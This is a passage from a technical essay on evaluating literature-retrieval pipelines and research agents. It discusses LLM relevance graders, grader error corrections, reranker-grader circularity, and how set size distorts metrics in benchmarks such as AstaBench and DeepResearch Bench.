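τ can be high even when κ is modest. To rank two systems correctly, a grader only has to give the better one a higher average, and averaging over dozens of queries smooths out random mistakes. A lenient grader raises every system's score, which doesn't change the order if the rise is similar for all. It also helps if some of the systems are very weak, because almost any grader will put them below the good ones.

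Rahmani and colleagues collected 42 sets of machine labels for the same 4,423 pairs of query and passage from TREC 2023. κ ranged from 0.06 to 0.29 on the four-point scale, while τ stayed between 0.83 and 0.95. These are five of the sets:

| Method | Model | κ | τ | Share labelled 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA prompt | GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.90 | 19% |
| Similar prompt, run by NIST | Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.94 | 27% |
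| Four criteria, graded separately | Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.95 | 60% |
| Training on earlier TREC labels | Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.95 | 15% |
| Ten generated questions per query | GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 2% |

TREC's assessors gave 27% of the passages a 2 or a 3. The two graders with the highest τ gave those labels to 15% and 60%. Either grader would do for ranking systems, but relevance density is an absolute share, and switching from the stricter grader to the more lenient one would roughly quadruple it. NIST's grader matched the assessors' 27% but never gave a 3, so if "highly relevant" meant a 3, every pipeline it graded would have a density of zero.

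Even when τ is high across all systems, the grader can also disagree with people about how to rank the best ones. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reviews two TREC studies. In the first, by Faggioli and colleagues, GPT-3.5 labelled the results of the TREC 2021 systems and τ was 0.86. In the second, Upadhyay and colleagues used UMBRELA on 75 systems from TREC 2024 and reported 0.89. When Clarke and Dietz looked only at the 20 systems that people had ranked highest, τ fell to 0.51, which means the grader put about a quarter of the pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking. Only 27 queries had human labels, so chance may explain some of the disagreement, but the result is still relevant to anyone choosing between two good pipelines, since that is the same kind of close comparison.

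Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested close comparisons more directly. They used human labels to build six artificial rankings, one perfect and five with a few good and bad results swapped. Every pair of rankings differed significantly by the human labels. Three Gemini models (1.0 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro) each misordered three of the 15 pairs on queries from 2019 (τ = 0.60) and one on queries from 2020 (τ = 0.87).

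More recently, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, with TREC's assessors over five years, with all labels reduced to relevant or not relevant. It ranked the systems by MAP@100, which takes account of all the relevant passages in the top 100, and by MRR@10, which takes account only of the position of the first relevant passage in the top ten.

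| TREC year | κ | τ for MAP@100 | τ for MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 2021 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 2022 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 2023 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

In most years, τ is clearly lower for MRR@10, probably because a single wrong label near the top can change a query's whole score. The κ of 0.42 for 2023 is much higher than Rahmani and colleagues' 0.29 for the same prompt and model, mostly because of the number of grades. Their figure rises to 0.40 when they merge the four grades into two.

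GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may agree with human graders more often. But a newer or larger model isn't necessarily a better grader. In Balog and colleagues' tests on the 2019 queries, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a κ of 0.27 on the four-point scale, while the larger 1.5 Pro had only 0.20.

### When errors reverse the order

The effect of a grader's errors on relevance density depends on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of relevant resources that the grader marks as relevant, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of irrelevant ones that it marks as relevant. If d is the true density,

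observed density = d × TPR + (1 − d) × FPR

Suppose pipeline X is slightly better than pipeline Y, but more of Y's irrelevant papers fool the grader:

| Pipeline | True density | TPR | FPR | Observed density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Y now appears to be the better pipeline. X's score happens to be exactly right because the grader wrongly rejects as many papers as it wrongly accepts.

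If the grader had the same error rates on both pipelines, their order could not reverse as long as TPR was higher than FPR. But the measured gap between them would be only (TPR − FPR) times the true gap.

Error rates differ between pipelines because irrelevant papers differ in how relevant they look. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, measured this on a collection of Wikipedia articles that people had labelled. They merged the rankings of the search systems submitted to a 2009 evaluation, then took irrelevant articles from three parts of the merged list. Converted into the two rates, their results are:

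| Grader | TPR | FPR at ranks 1–100 | FPR at ranks 400–500 | FPR at ranks 700–800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

All three graders made the most false positives among the articles that search systems had ranked highest. A pipeline whose mistakes are near misses will therefore get more undeserved credit than one whose mistakes are obviously off topic. The measured false positive rates differ enough to reverse the order of two pipelines. If GPT-4.1 mini graded X and Y, and X's irrelevant papers resembled the lowest-ranked articles while Y's resembled the highest-ranked, X would score 0.36 and Y 0.40.

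Llama 3.1 8B labels 90% of the relevant articles as relevant, but also 70% of the highly ranked irrelevant ones. At those rates, a true gap of 0.10 between two pipelines would appear as 0.02.

It is less clear which features of a document cause false positives. Balog and colleagues describe an experiment by Alaofi and colleagues in which most models were, to some degree, more likely to accept an irrelevant passage with the query's words inserted at random positions. In ordinary articles, Saha and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.26 to 0.28, between keyword similarity and Llama's relevance scores. Both results can hold because only the first concerns altered text. Research agents search the open web, where site owners have an incentive to make such alterations.

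An LLM grader can also give a document the correct label based on the wrong passage. Saha and colleagues asked the models to copy out the relevant passages from articles in which people had already highlighted them. On the 2009 collection, when its prompt included longer articles as examples, Llama 3.1 8B copied more than half of the article in about 81% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini was more selective, but in its most precise set-up on that collection, only about 62% of what it copied matched the human highlights. Both models did worse when the relevant text was split between several places, and precision tended to be low for long articles with little relevant text. The grader's error rates may therefore be different for a pipeline that returns full reports than for one that returns abstracts.

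### Correcting the score with a human sample

If the evaluator knows both rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true density:

d = (observed density − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For Y this gives (0.5425 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.45. The rates have to come from Y's own results. Using X's FPR of 0.10 would give 0.55, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

The formula also magnifies errors when the grader is weak. With Llama 3.1 8B's rates for highly ranked articles, the denominator is only 0.20, so an error of 0.02 in the observed density becomes an error of 0.10 in the corrected estimate. If the two rates are equal, the grader's labels carry no information and no correction is possible.

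A simpler method works when people label a random sample of the pipeline's results. Suppose Y returned 2,000 papers over many requests and the grader marked 54% of them as relevant. An expert labels a random 100 of them and marks 45 as relevant, while the grader had marked 54 of the same 100. The grader overestimated the density by 0.09 on this sample, so the corrected density is 0.54 − 0.09 = 0.45.

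The sample has to include papers the grader rejected, because an expert who checks only accepted papers will find false positives but none of the relevant papers the grader missed.

A sample of 100 human labels is too small to settle close comparisons. With the error rates in the example, the corrected density has a margin of error of about ±0.08. The expert's 100 labels alone would give about ±0.10, so the grader's 2,000 labels add little. Showing that X is better than Y would take roughly 400 human labels for each pipeline. The correction helps much more when the grader is accurate, because its labels then differ from the expert's on only a few papers.

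### When the same kind of model searches and grades

The errors described so far came from a grader that had no part in the search. Clarke and Dietz argue that LLM grading has a deeper problem, because grading and reranking are the same task. A reranker predicts how relevant each passage is and sorts the passages by that prediction, while a grader uses the same prediction as a label. If developers can rank results with any automatic method, their best choice is to use the grader itself, which would give their system an almost perfect score even if people found the results no better.

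A team from the University of Waterloo showed this at TREC 2024. They pooled the top 20 results from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade the pool, and used further GPT-4o comparisons to order the best passages. Their entry ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under human labels.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They used UMBRELA's labels to rerank the results of all the TREC 2024 systems, then scored the new rankings with the same labels:

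| Systems compared | τ with human ranking, original results | τ after reranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five after reranking, the grader put seven of the ten pairs in the wrong order (τ = −0.40). Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades.

This is the extreme case, since the same labels were used both to rerank the results and to grade them. In the simulation, reranking with UMBRELA also consistently improved the results by human standards. An LLM can therefore be a very good reranker, which is why it becomes a poor grader for systems that use it to rerank.

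Balog and colleagues tested a case in which the reranker and the grader were different models. All the rankings reordered the same 100 passages per query, which an ordinary keyword search had found. These are some of the nDCG scores on the 2019 queries, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the grader:

| Ranking | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.89 | 0.86 |
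| Same, with the best and worst results swapped | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Reranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Reranking by RankT5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Keyword search only | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The grader scored both LLM rerankers above the perfect ranking. RankT5 is built on T5, an older Google model outside the Gemini family, so the effect extends beyond a model grading itself or a closely related model.

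However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the grader. The perfect ranking counts as perfect only because the researchers built it from the same human labels they used to score it. Some of those labels will be wrong, and a sound grader would give the ranking a lower score because of them. The results show that LLM rerankers and LLM graders agree with each other where people disagree with both, but not which judgment is right in each case. Labels from a second group of people would help settle that.

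Meng and colleagues turned eight rerankers from three families into graders. Each one graded the results of a keyword search and the reranked results from all eight. Every reranker tended to give its highest scores to its own results and those of its family. For instance, RankLLaMA-7B ranked its own results first and RankLLaMA-13B's second, while RankLLaMA-13B did the reverse.

The preference also extended across model families. RankLLaMA and monoT5, which give a relevance score without any written reasoning, each rated its own results best and the other's second best. Both gave much lower ratings to the third family, Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Those ratings were sometimes close to the ones they gave the plain keyword search. Choosing a grader from another family therefore gives less protection if the two models work in a similar way.

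LLM graders might also favour text written by LLMs. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs and found no sign that Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the rewritten versions higher. The test covered only one pair of models and one kind of rewriting, but it suggests that the bias lies more in which documents a model selects than in how they are written.

### The case for LLM labels

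Upadhyay and colleagues concluded the opposite from the TREC 2024 results, arguing that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well whole systems perform. Having people correct the labels, or judge only the passages that UMBRELA had not filtered out, did not raise the correlation with fully manual labels.

Human labels are also imperfect. According to Balog and colleagues' review, Alaofi and colleagues found that larger models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, at least when labels were simply relevant or not relevant. A κ of 0.45 may therefore be close to the highest we can expect on some collections.

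The review also describes Microsoft's Bing, which has reportedly used LLM labels alongside expert labels since late 2022. Microsoft chose its prompt by comparing the labels with feedback from real searchers, and found that the model did substantially better than outside labellers. Trained assessors still check the model's labels regularly.

Human labels also have gaps, as they do in any pooled collection. In Meng and colleagues' tests on the 2021 queries, TREC's assessors had labelled 97% of the top ten results from RankLLaMA-7B but only 76% of those from Rank1-7B. An LLM can label every result, which is a large advantage when evaluating research agents that search the open web and find pages no assessor has seen.

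These points support using LLMs for most of the labeling, but they don't answer Clarke and Dietz's objection that agreement with people on past systems doesn't show how a grader will rate a system built to score well on it. Balog and colleagues want LLM graders to save human effort rather than replace people. This middle position seems the most sensible.

### InnoEval's filter and its grader

InnoEval has the ingredients for this kind of circularity, since DeepSeek-V3.2 helps to filter the results and then grades them. The filter ranks each resource by

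0.2 × similarity score + 0.8 × LLM score

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A paper with a similarity of 0.9 and an LLM score of 0.5 gets a combined score of 0.58. A paper with a similarity of 0.5 and an LLM score of 0.7 gets 0.66 and ranks higher, even though it is much less similar to the idea.

A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Ten of 30 candidate papers are highly relevant. The model recognises nine of them and also accepts five of the other 20, and the filter keeps ten of these 14 papers at random. On average, 6.4 of the ten papers it keeps will be highly relevant.

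| Who grades the ten papers | Relevance density |
|---|---|
| An expert who makes no mistakes | 0.64 |
| An unrelated model with the same error rates | 0.67 |
| The same model, repeating its earlier judgments | 1.00 |

The filter removes only the papers that the model classifies as irrelevant, so any irrelevant papers that remain are ones it misjudged as relevant. When the same model grades them, it will tend to make the same mistake.

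We can only infer such a bias in InnoEval's published scores from its design, because the comparison of search engines doesn't measure it. The bias could be smaller than in the example, since the filter and the grader may use different prompts and the similarity score has some influence. Qiao and colleagues combined the two scores partly to limit the model's bias. They also ran the rival systems on DeepSeek-V3.2, so any rival that filters its results with the model could get a similar boost. InnoEval would gain an unfair advantage only to the extent that it relies on the model's judgment more than its rivals do.

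Qiao and colleagues used a separate judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, to compare the systems' written evaluations. Having o4-mini grade the retrieved sets as well would be a simple first test. If InnoEval's lead in relevance density stayed about the same, circularity would be a less likely explanation for it.

### Two checks against people

The labels behind coverage scores need checking too. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, an LLM labels which references in an expert's list are important. Patel and colleagues compared these labels with people's and found that they matched for 65.9% of the references. The LLM missed about half of the references that people labeled important.

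Whether 65.9% agreement is good depends on how common important references are. If people called half of the references important, a coin toss would agree with them 50% of the time, and the LLM's κ would be about 0.32.

The missing references shrink the list used to calculate reference coverage. Suppose people would call ten references important and the LLM labels only five of them as important. If the five are typical, the score will be right on average, but each reference will move it by 20 percentage points instead of 10. If the five are mostly famous papers, which are probably easier to retrieve, the score will also be too high.

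Samuel and colleagues compared an LLM's nugget labels with human labels. The LLM found 90% of the nuggets that people had found (recall), but only 69% of its labels agreed with the human labels (precision). It therefore assigned about 30% more labels than people did (0.90 / 0.69 = 1.30).

This kind of error favours large sets, because one false label makes a nugget count as covered. If the grader has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a particular missing nugget in any one paper, the chance that it does so at least once is 5% for Narrow's five papers, 18% for Broad's 20 and 33% for Padded's 40. Padded could therefore score higher than Broad on subtopic recall even if it contained no extra facts.

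α-nDCG can take some account of these errors through its setting α. A precision of 69% points to an α of about 0.7 instead of the common 0.5, which means less credit for repeats.

### A procedure for grading

1. List every model that reranks or filters results in the pipelines under comparison, and choose a grader from a different family. If possible, add a second grader that works differently from the first. If the two disagree about which pipeline is better, the order is in doubt.

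2. Fix the model version, the prompt, the scale and the threshold before looking at any scores. Merge the results of all the pipelines, remove duplicates and hide which pipeline found what. Grade each resource separately, because Balog and colleagues cite evidence that earlier documents in a batch affect the labels of later ones.

3. Ask the grader to copy out the passage that justifies each positive label. People can then check a label quickly, and a grader that copies out half of the document is probably not judging carefully.

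4. Draw a random sample of about 100 resources from each pipeline, including ones that the grader rejected. Have people label them without seeing the grader's labels, and have two people label some of the same resources to show how often people agree with each other. Then work out TPR, FPR and the corrected density for each pipeline separately.

5. Run the grader at least three times, and at least once more with a reworded prompt. Identical runs reveal only random variation, which can be tiny even when the labels are poor. NIST's three runs of Llama 3 8B in Rahmani and colleagues' collection all had a κ of 0.19 and the same τ to four decimal places.

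6. Report the corrected densities with their margins of error. If the difference between two pipelines could easily be due to chance, either label more resources by hand or call the result a tie.

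## Comparing pipelines that return different numbers of items

Broad and Padded find the same ten highly relevant papers, but Padded also returns 20 that are off topic. The usual scores either miss this difference or rank a pipeline that found a single paper above both:

| Pipeline | Papers returned | Highly relevant papers | Topic coverage | Relevance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
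| Narrow | 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Broad | 20 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Padded | 40 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

A raw count of highly relevant papers ties Broad with Padded, and so does topic coverage. Relevance density separates them but puts Single first.

### When another paper raises the score

Suppose a pipeline has returned n papers, of which h are highly relevant, and could add one more that has a chance p of being highly relevant. The expected density after adding it is (h + p) / (n + 1), which is higher than h / n only if

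p > h / n

Adding a paper therefore raises the set's expected density only if the paper is more likely to be relevant than the average paper already in the set. Narrow has a density of 0.80, so adding a paper with a 70% chance of being relevant would lower its expected density to 4.7 / 6, or 0.78, even though most people researching wildfires would want that paper.

A well-ranked list puts the papers most likely to be relevant first, so its expected density never rises as the list gets longer. A developer who cared only about density would cut every list to one paper, as Single does.

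A raw count of relevant papers has the opposite problem. Adding any paper with a nonzero chance of being relevant raises the expected count, so the best strategy is to return everything.

F1 lies between these extremes. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If H highly relevant papers exist, precision is h / n, recall is h / H, and

F1 = 2 × (h/n) × (h/H) / (h/n + h/H) = 2h / (n + H)

Adding a paper changes this to 2(h + p) / (n + 1 + H). Multiplying out shows that the new value is higher only if p(n + H) > h, which means

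p > h / (n + H) = F1 / 2

With H = 20, the four pipelines get these scores:

| Pipeline | F1 | Chance needed to raise F1 | Chance needed to raise density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.50 | Over 25% | Over 50% |
| Padded | 0.33 | Over 17% | Over 25% |
| Narrow | 0.32 | Over 16% | Over 80% |
| Single | 0.10 | Over 5% | No paper can raise it |

F1 ranks Broad first and Single last. Narrow and Single could raise their scores by finding more relevant papers, while each of Padded's off-topic papers lowers its score. Adding a paper that is more likely than not to be relevant always raises expected F1, because the threshold probability for including a paper is never above 50%.

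The drawback is that F1 requires H, which nobody knows on the open web. The estimate affects both the ranking and the gaps:

| Pipeline | F1 if H = 12 | F1 if H = 20 | F1 if H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Padded | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Narrow | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Single | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Broad ranks first in every column, but the order of Narrow and Padded depends on the column. When H is much larger than n, the size of the set hardly affects the denominator, so F1 behaves like a raw count and padding barely lowers it. F1 behaves more like density when H is small.

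### Fixed cutoffs and curves

A simpler remedy is to score only the first k results from each pipeline. Suppose Broad's highly relevant papers are at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 18, and Narrow's are at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5. With a cutoff of five, both pipelines have a precision of 0.80, so the gap between their densities (0.50 for Broad and 0.80 for Narrow) came entirely from the different lengths of their lists.

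However, a cutoff of five gives Broad no credit for its six other good papers. The cutoff should match the number of papers the agent can read, which may vary between requests.

The evaluator also needs a rule for lists that are shorter than the cutoff. At k = 20, dividing Narrow's four good papers by the five it returned gives 0.80, which rewards it for stopping early. Dividing by 20 gives 0.20 and removes that reward, but it counts each empty place as an irrelevant paper. Under that rule, Broad and Padded both score 10/40 at k = 40, even though Broad returned nothing after its 20th paper.

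A curve shows what each pipeline has found after any number of papers, which avoids choosing a single cutoff. These are the highly relevant papers found so far, with two possible orders for Padded, one where the off-topic papers all come last and one where they alternate with Broad's papers.

| Papers read | Narrow | Broad | Padded, off-topic last | Padded, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
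| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No pipeline is ahead of Broad at any point. The table also shows that padding delays the good papers if off-topic ones are mixed in with them. When the off-topic papers come last, they only waste the time of someone who reads to the end.

An evaluator can draw the same curve for topic coverage or subtopic recall. This takes more labelling and often doesn't show a clear winner. If one pipeline leads for the first ten papers and another leads after that, neither is better overall, and the choice depends on how much the agent will read. Drawing a curve also requires an order for the documents. For an agent that searches over several rounds, the order in which it opened them is a natural choice.

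### Equal budgets

An evaluator can give every pipeline the same budget in advance instead of trimming the results afterwards. The budget can limit documents, tokens, search calls or money, but pipelines that use the same amount of one may use very different amounts of the others.

Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, describe seven research agents that they entered in a TREC task on writing reports from retrieved sources. All seven searched the same collection of web documents. These are the averages per topic for four of them:

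| Agent | Searches | Input tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| facetrag | 33.7 | 412,000 | $0.11 |
| sol-research-first | 31.4 | 700,000 | $2.82 |
| sol-default | 23.9 | 385,000 | $1.57 |
| owa-glm5 | 12.7 | 415,000 | $0.52 |

The costs include writing the report. facetrag searched the most but cost about 1/27 as much as sol-research-first, partly because it runs on cheaper open-weight models. On an average topic, a limit of 20 searches would restrict every agent here except owa-glm5, while a limit of $1 would restrict only the two "sol" agents, which use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

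Documents are an awkward unit for comparing pipelines because their lengths vary. Ten abstracts might take up 3,000 tokens and ten full papers 100,000. A search can also return more passages than requested. Some of the agents that Zendel and colleagues built automatically fetch the passages before and after each of the top five results, so a search for ten passages can return up to 20.

A token budget accounts for length, but it favours pipelines that return short extracts, which may leave out details that the writer needs. A budget of search calls helps test how well an agent writes queries, but it doesn't control how much each query returns, as the uneven page counts in DRBench Pro showed.

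Agents with the same maximum budget may also use different amounts of it. The instructions for sol-default allowed up to 100 rounds of research, but it made only about 24 searches per topic. Forcing agents to use the whole budget would be artificial, since an agent that had already found everything would have to add irrelevant papers. It is probably better to run each agent with several limits and plot the results as a curve.

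InnoEval merges each round's results with those it kept earlier and filters them again, so its set doesn't grow with the number of rounds. But comparisons with rival systems are uneven unless those systems also return about 30 resources. Dividing by set size, as Qiao and colleagues do, could still let a rival score higher by stopping early.

### Scoring only the five best

Broad and Padded tie on the average relevance of the five best documents, the score in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. This score can even favour large sets. Suppose that a model gives every document a random relevance score between 0 and 1, so no pipeline is really better than any other. On average, n random scores divide the range into equal steps of 1/(n + 1). The five highest then average

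1 − 3 / (n + 1)

With random scores, the measure would average 0.50 for a set of five documents, 0.86 for 20 and 0.93 for 40. Real scores aren't random, but they do contain errors, and a larger set is more likely to include documents that score too high. The researchers describe the measure as an estimate of an agent's "peak retrieval power". That description is fair, but the measure is only suitable for comparing pipelines that return sets of similar size.

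The amount retrieved can also affect measures of how well an agent uses its sources. The same paper scores agents from 0 to 1 on how much they neglect the most relevant material they retrieve (lower is better). Salesforce's open-source agent scored 0.10, while five commercial agents scored between 0.24 and 0.48. The researchers suggest that Salesforce's agent did well because it retrieved a narrower range of material, so it had less competing for its attention. Salesforce's agent also left 28% of the requirements in users' questions unaddressed, more than any other agent for which they could measure this.

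### AstaBench's paper-finding score

Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, combine several of these remedies in a score for finding papers. AstaBench is a set of tests for research agents from the Allen Institute for AI, and its paper-finding test has 333 queries:

- 48 look for one known paper, such as "the alpha-geometry paper".
- 43 use only metadata, such as "acl 2024 papers that cite the transformers paper".
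- 242 describe the content of the papers that the user wants.

For queries about known papers and metadata, the researchers have the complete answer, so they use F1. For metadata queries, they wrote code that finds every matching paper. Nobody has a complete list of matching papers for queries about content, so an LLM checks each returned paper against a list of criteria, using passages that the agent supplies as evidence. The researchers can calculate precision from these checks, but not recall.

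The researchers considered simply counting the relevant papers. They rejected this because the count has no upper limit, which makes it hard to combine with AstaBench's other scores. They estimate recall instead:

1. They run several versions of their own search agent, PaperFinder, with a very lenient threshold for relevance, and merge the results.
2. They multiply the number of papers found by a factor between 2 and 10, to allow for papers that these runs missed. Smaller sets get a larger factor because they are less reliable.
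3. They call the result k, count the relevant papers among an agent's first k results, and divide by k.
4. They combine this estimated recall with nDCG:

score = 2 × recall × nDCG / (recall + nDCG)

The cutoff in step 3 keeps recall from exceeding 1 if the estimate k is too low. If k were 20 and an agent found 30 relevant papers, its recall would be 1.5 without the cutoff. The cutoff also discourages agents from submitting irrelevant papers, since any near the top take up some of the k places.

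Bragg and colleagues use nDCG instead of precision because it rewards good ranking, and they consider precision "mostly redundant" once nDCG and recall are combined. The four invented pipelines show what this leaves out. Suppose that PaperFinder's runs find ten wildfire papers and the factor is 2, so that k is 20, which happens to be correct:

| Pipeline | Estimated recall | nDCG | AstaBench's score | F1 |
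|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Padded, off-topic last | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Padded, alternating | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Narrow | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Single | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The nDCG column compares each list with the best order of its own results. A different ideal order would change the numbers, but Broad would still tie with Padded when the off-topic papers come last. Irrelevant papers add nothing to nDCG and incur no penalty, and papers after rank 20 can't affect the estimated recall.

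This tie is reasonable for a person who stops reading when the results get worse, but less reasonable for an agent that uses compute to process everything it retrieves.

The factor in step 2 has a large effect too. If it were 10 instead of 2, k would be 100, and both Broad and the alternating version of Padded would score 0.18. An estimate that is far too high therefore lowers every score and almost removes the penalty for padding. Because scores depend on this estimate, a score of 0.40 doesn't mean that an agent found 40% of the relevant papers.

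These are some of the results with models from 2025. The scores are out of 100 and cover all three types of query. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Model | Score | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Paper Finder | Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o | 39.7 ± 3.1 | $0.06 |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 26.4 ± 3.9 | $0.43 |
| Smolagents Coder | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1 ± 3.5 | $0.98 |
| ReAct | GPT-5 mini | 22.0 ± 3.7 | $0.06 |
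| ReAct | o3 | 19.3 ± 3.7 | $0.52 |
| You.com Search API | Not stated | 7.2 ± 2.0 | Not stated |
| ReAct | Llama 4 Scout | 5.4 ± 2.2 | $2.82 |

ReAct is a simple loop in which a model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. Smolagents Coder works similarly but uses its tools by writing Python code. Asta Paper Finder is the version of PaperFinder that the researchers entered in their own benchmark, and it clearly outscores the general agents.

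Some features of the test may have helped Asta Paper Finder. The estimates of k came from related systems, and like the benchmark's judge, Asta Paper Finder uses an LLM to split each query into criteria and check papers against them. However, the researchers deliberately chose queries that had been difficult for PaperFinder.

Bragg and colleagues report cost next to the score instead of setting a spending limit, and they mark the agents that no other agent beats on both. They calculate costs from a fixed list of prices, so a later price cut can't change the comparison. In their table, GPT-5 mini matched Claude Sonnet 4 for about a sixteenth of the cost, while Llama 4 Scout was the most expensive model despite its low price per token. The researchers explain that weaker models often take more steps or get stuck in loops.

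### Counting citations without a limit

Some current benchmarks do not control for size. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. To evaluate retrieval, an LLM extracts each statement in a report and the web page it cites, then checks whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these pairs that pass. "Effective citations" is the average number that pass per task, with no limit on the length of the report or the number of citations.

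| Agent | Effective citations | Citation accuracy | Unsupported citations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 111.21 | 81.44% | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.79 | 77.96% | 12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.26 | 90.24% | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 8.15 | 83.59% | 2 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. Gemini provided more than three times as many supported citations as Perplexity, but also about eight times as many unsupported ones.

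Counting effective citations creates the same incentive as a raw count, because adding a citation with even a 10% chance of being correct raises the expected score. The benchmark counts statements that give the same fact from the same page only once, but an agent that cites five pages for one fact would still get credit for five citations.

Reporting accuracy next to the count makes such padding visible. More citations don't necessarily mean lower accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search had 32.48 effective citations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 9.78, but both were about 94% accurate. Neither measure shows how the agents would have performed with equal space. Scoring the first 20 citations in each report, or asking for reports of the same length, would give a fairer comparison.

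### Surveys with very different reading lists

*InsightRAG* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds a reading list for a literature survey. The system starts from one paper and follows citations that other researchers have discussed in their related-work sections. Lin, Zhang and colleagues compared it with seven other methods on ten computer science topics. They measured coverage against the references in a human-written survey, and correctness as the share of retrieved papers that an LLM judged to be on topic.

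| Method | Papers retrieved, all topics | Coverage | Correctness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightRAG | 1,879 | 0.410 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| SurveyGen | 246 | 0.095 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Embedding search, online | 993 | 0.103 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| SurveyForge | 1,063 | 0.105 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Embedding search, offline | 500 | 0.077 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Keyword search, online | 1,995 | 0.106 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Keyword search, offline | 500 | 0.068 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
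| AutoSurvey | 2,063 | 0.059 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The number of papers retrieved can't by itself explain InsightRAG's lead, since AutoSurvey and the online keyword search retrieved more papers and covered far less. The comparison with SurveyGen is harder to interpret because SurveyGen retrieved only about 25 papers per topic. For a survey with 150 references, it could cover at most about 17% of them. It nearly matched the coverage of the online keyword search with an eighth as many papers, and we can't tell from the table how much it would have found with a longer list.

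The two offline searches each retrieved 500 papers, and the embedding search did better on both coverage and correctness. Online, the keyword search retrieved twice as many papers as the embedding search, but its coverage was only 0.003 higher.

The F1 in this table also differs from the usual one because coverage counts only papers that the human survey cites, while correctness accepts any paper on the topic. Adding on-topic papers that the survey left out can therefore raise correctness without changing coverage, so the rule that p must exceed F1/2 no longer applies. Such papers can still be useful. Experts judged 90 of 100 papers that only InsightRAG had found, and that were missing from the human reference lists, to be valid related work.

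The finished surveys also differed in size. Lin and colleagues measured how many of the human survey's key points each one included. The three methods that cited more than 1,000 references over the ten topics scored 55, 60 and 63, and the three that cited fewer than 300 scored 52, 53 and 54. AutoSurvey scored highest despite having the lowest coverage in the table. Longer surveys may have scored higher because they had more chances to mention each point.

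### Longer reports and higher coverage at TREC

Zendel and colleagues looked at the effect of length more directly. Their agents wrote reports of up to 1,024 words on 119 topics, and NIST evaluated the reports on 42 of these. For a first batch of 17 topics, people wrote the list of points that a report should cover. For a second batch of 25, one of the lists consisted of nuggets that a program had generated. An LLM decided which items each report fully covered. The table gives the average share:

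| Agent | Average words, all 119 topics | First batch, human list | Second batch, automatic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| sol-research-first | 937 | 0.887 | 0.560 |
| sol-default | 883 | 0.861 | 0.563 |
| brief-hybrid | 834 | 0.909 | 0.565 |
| brief-base | 830 | 0.862 | 0.555 |
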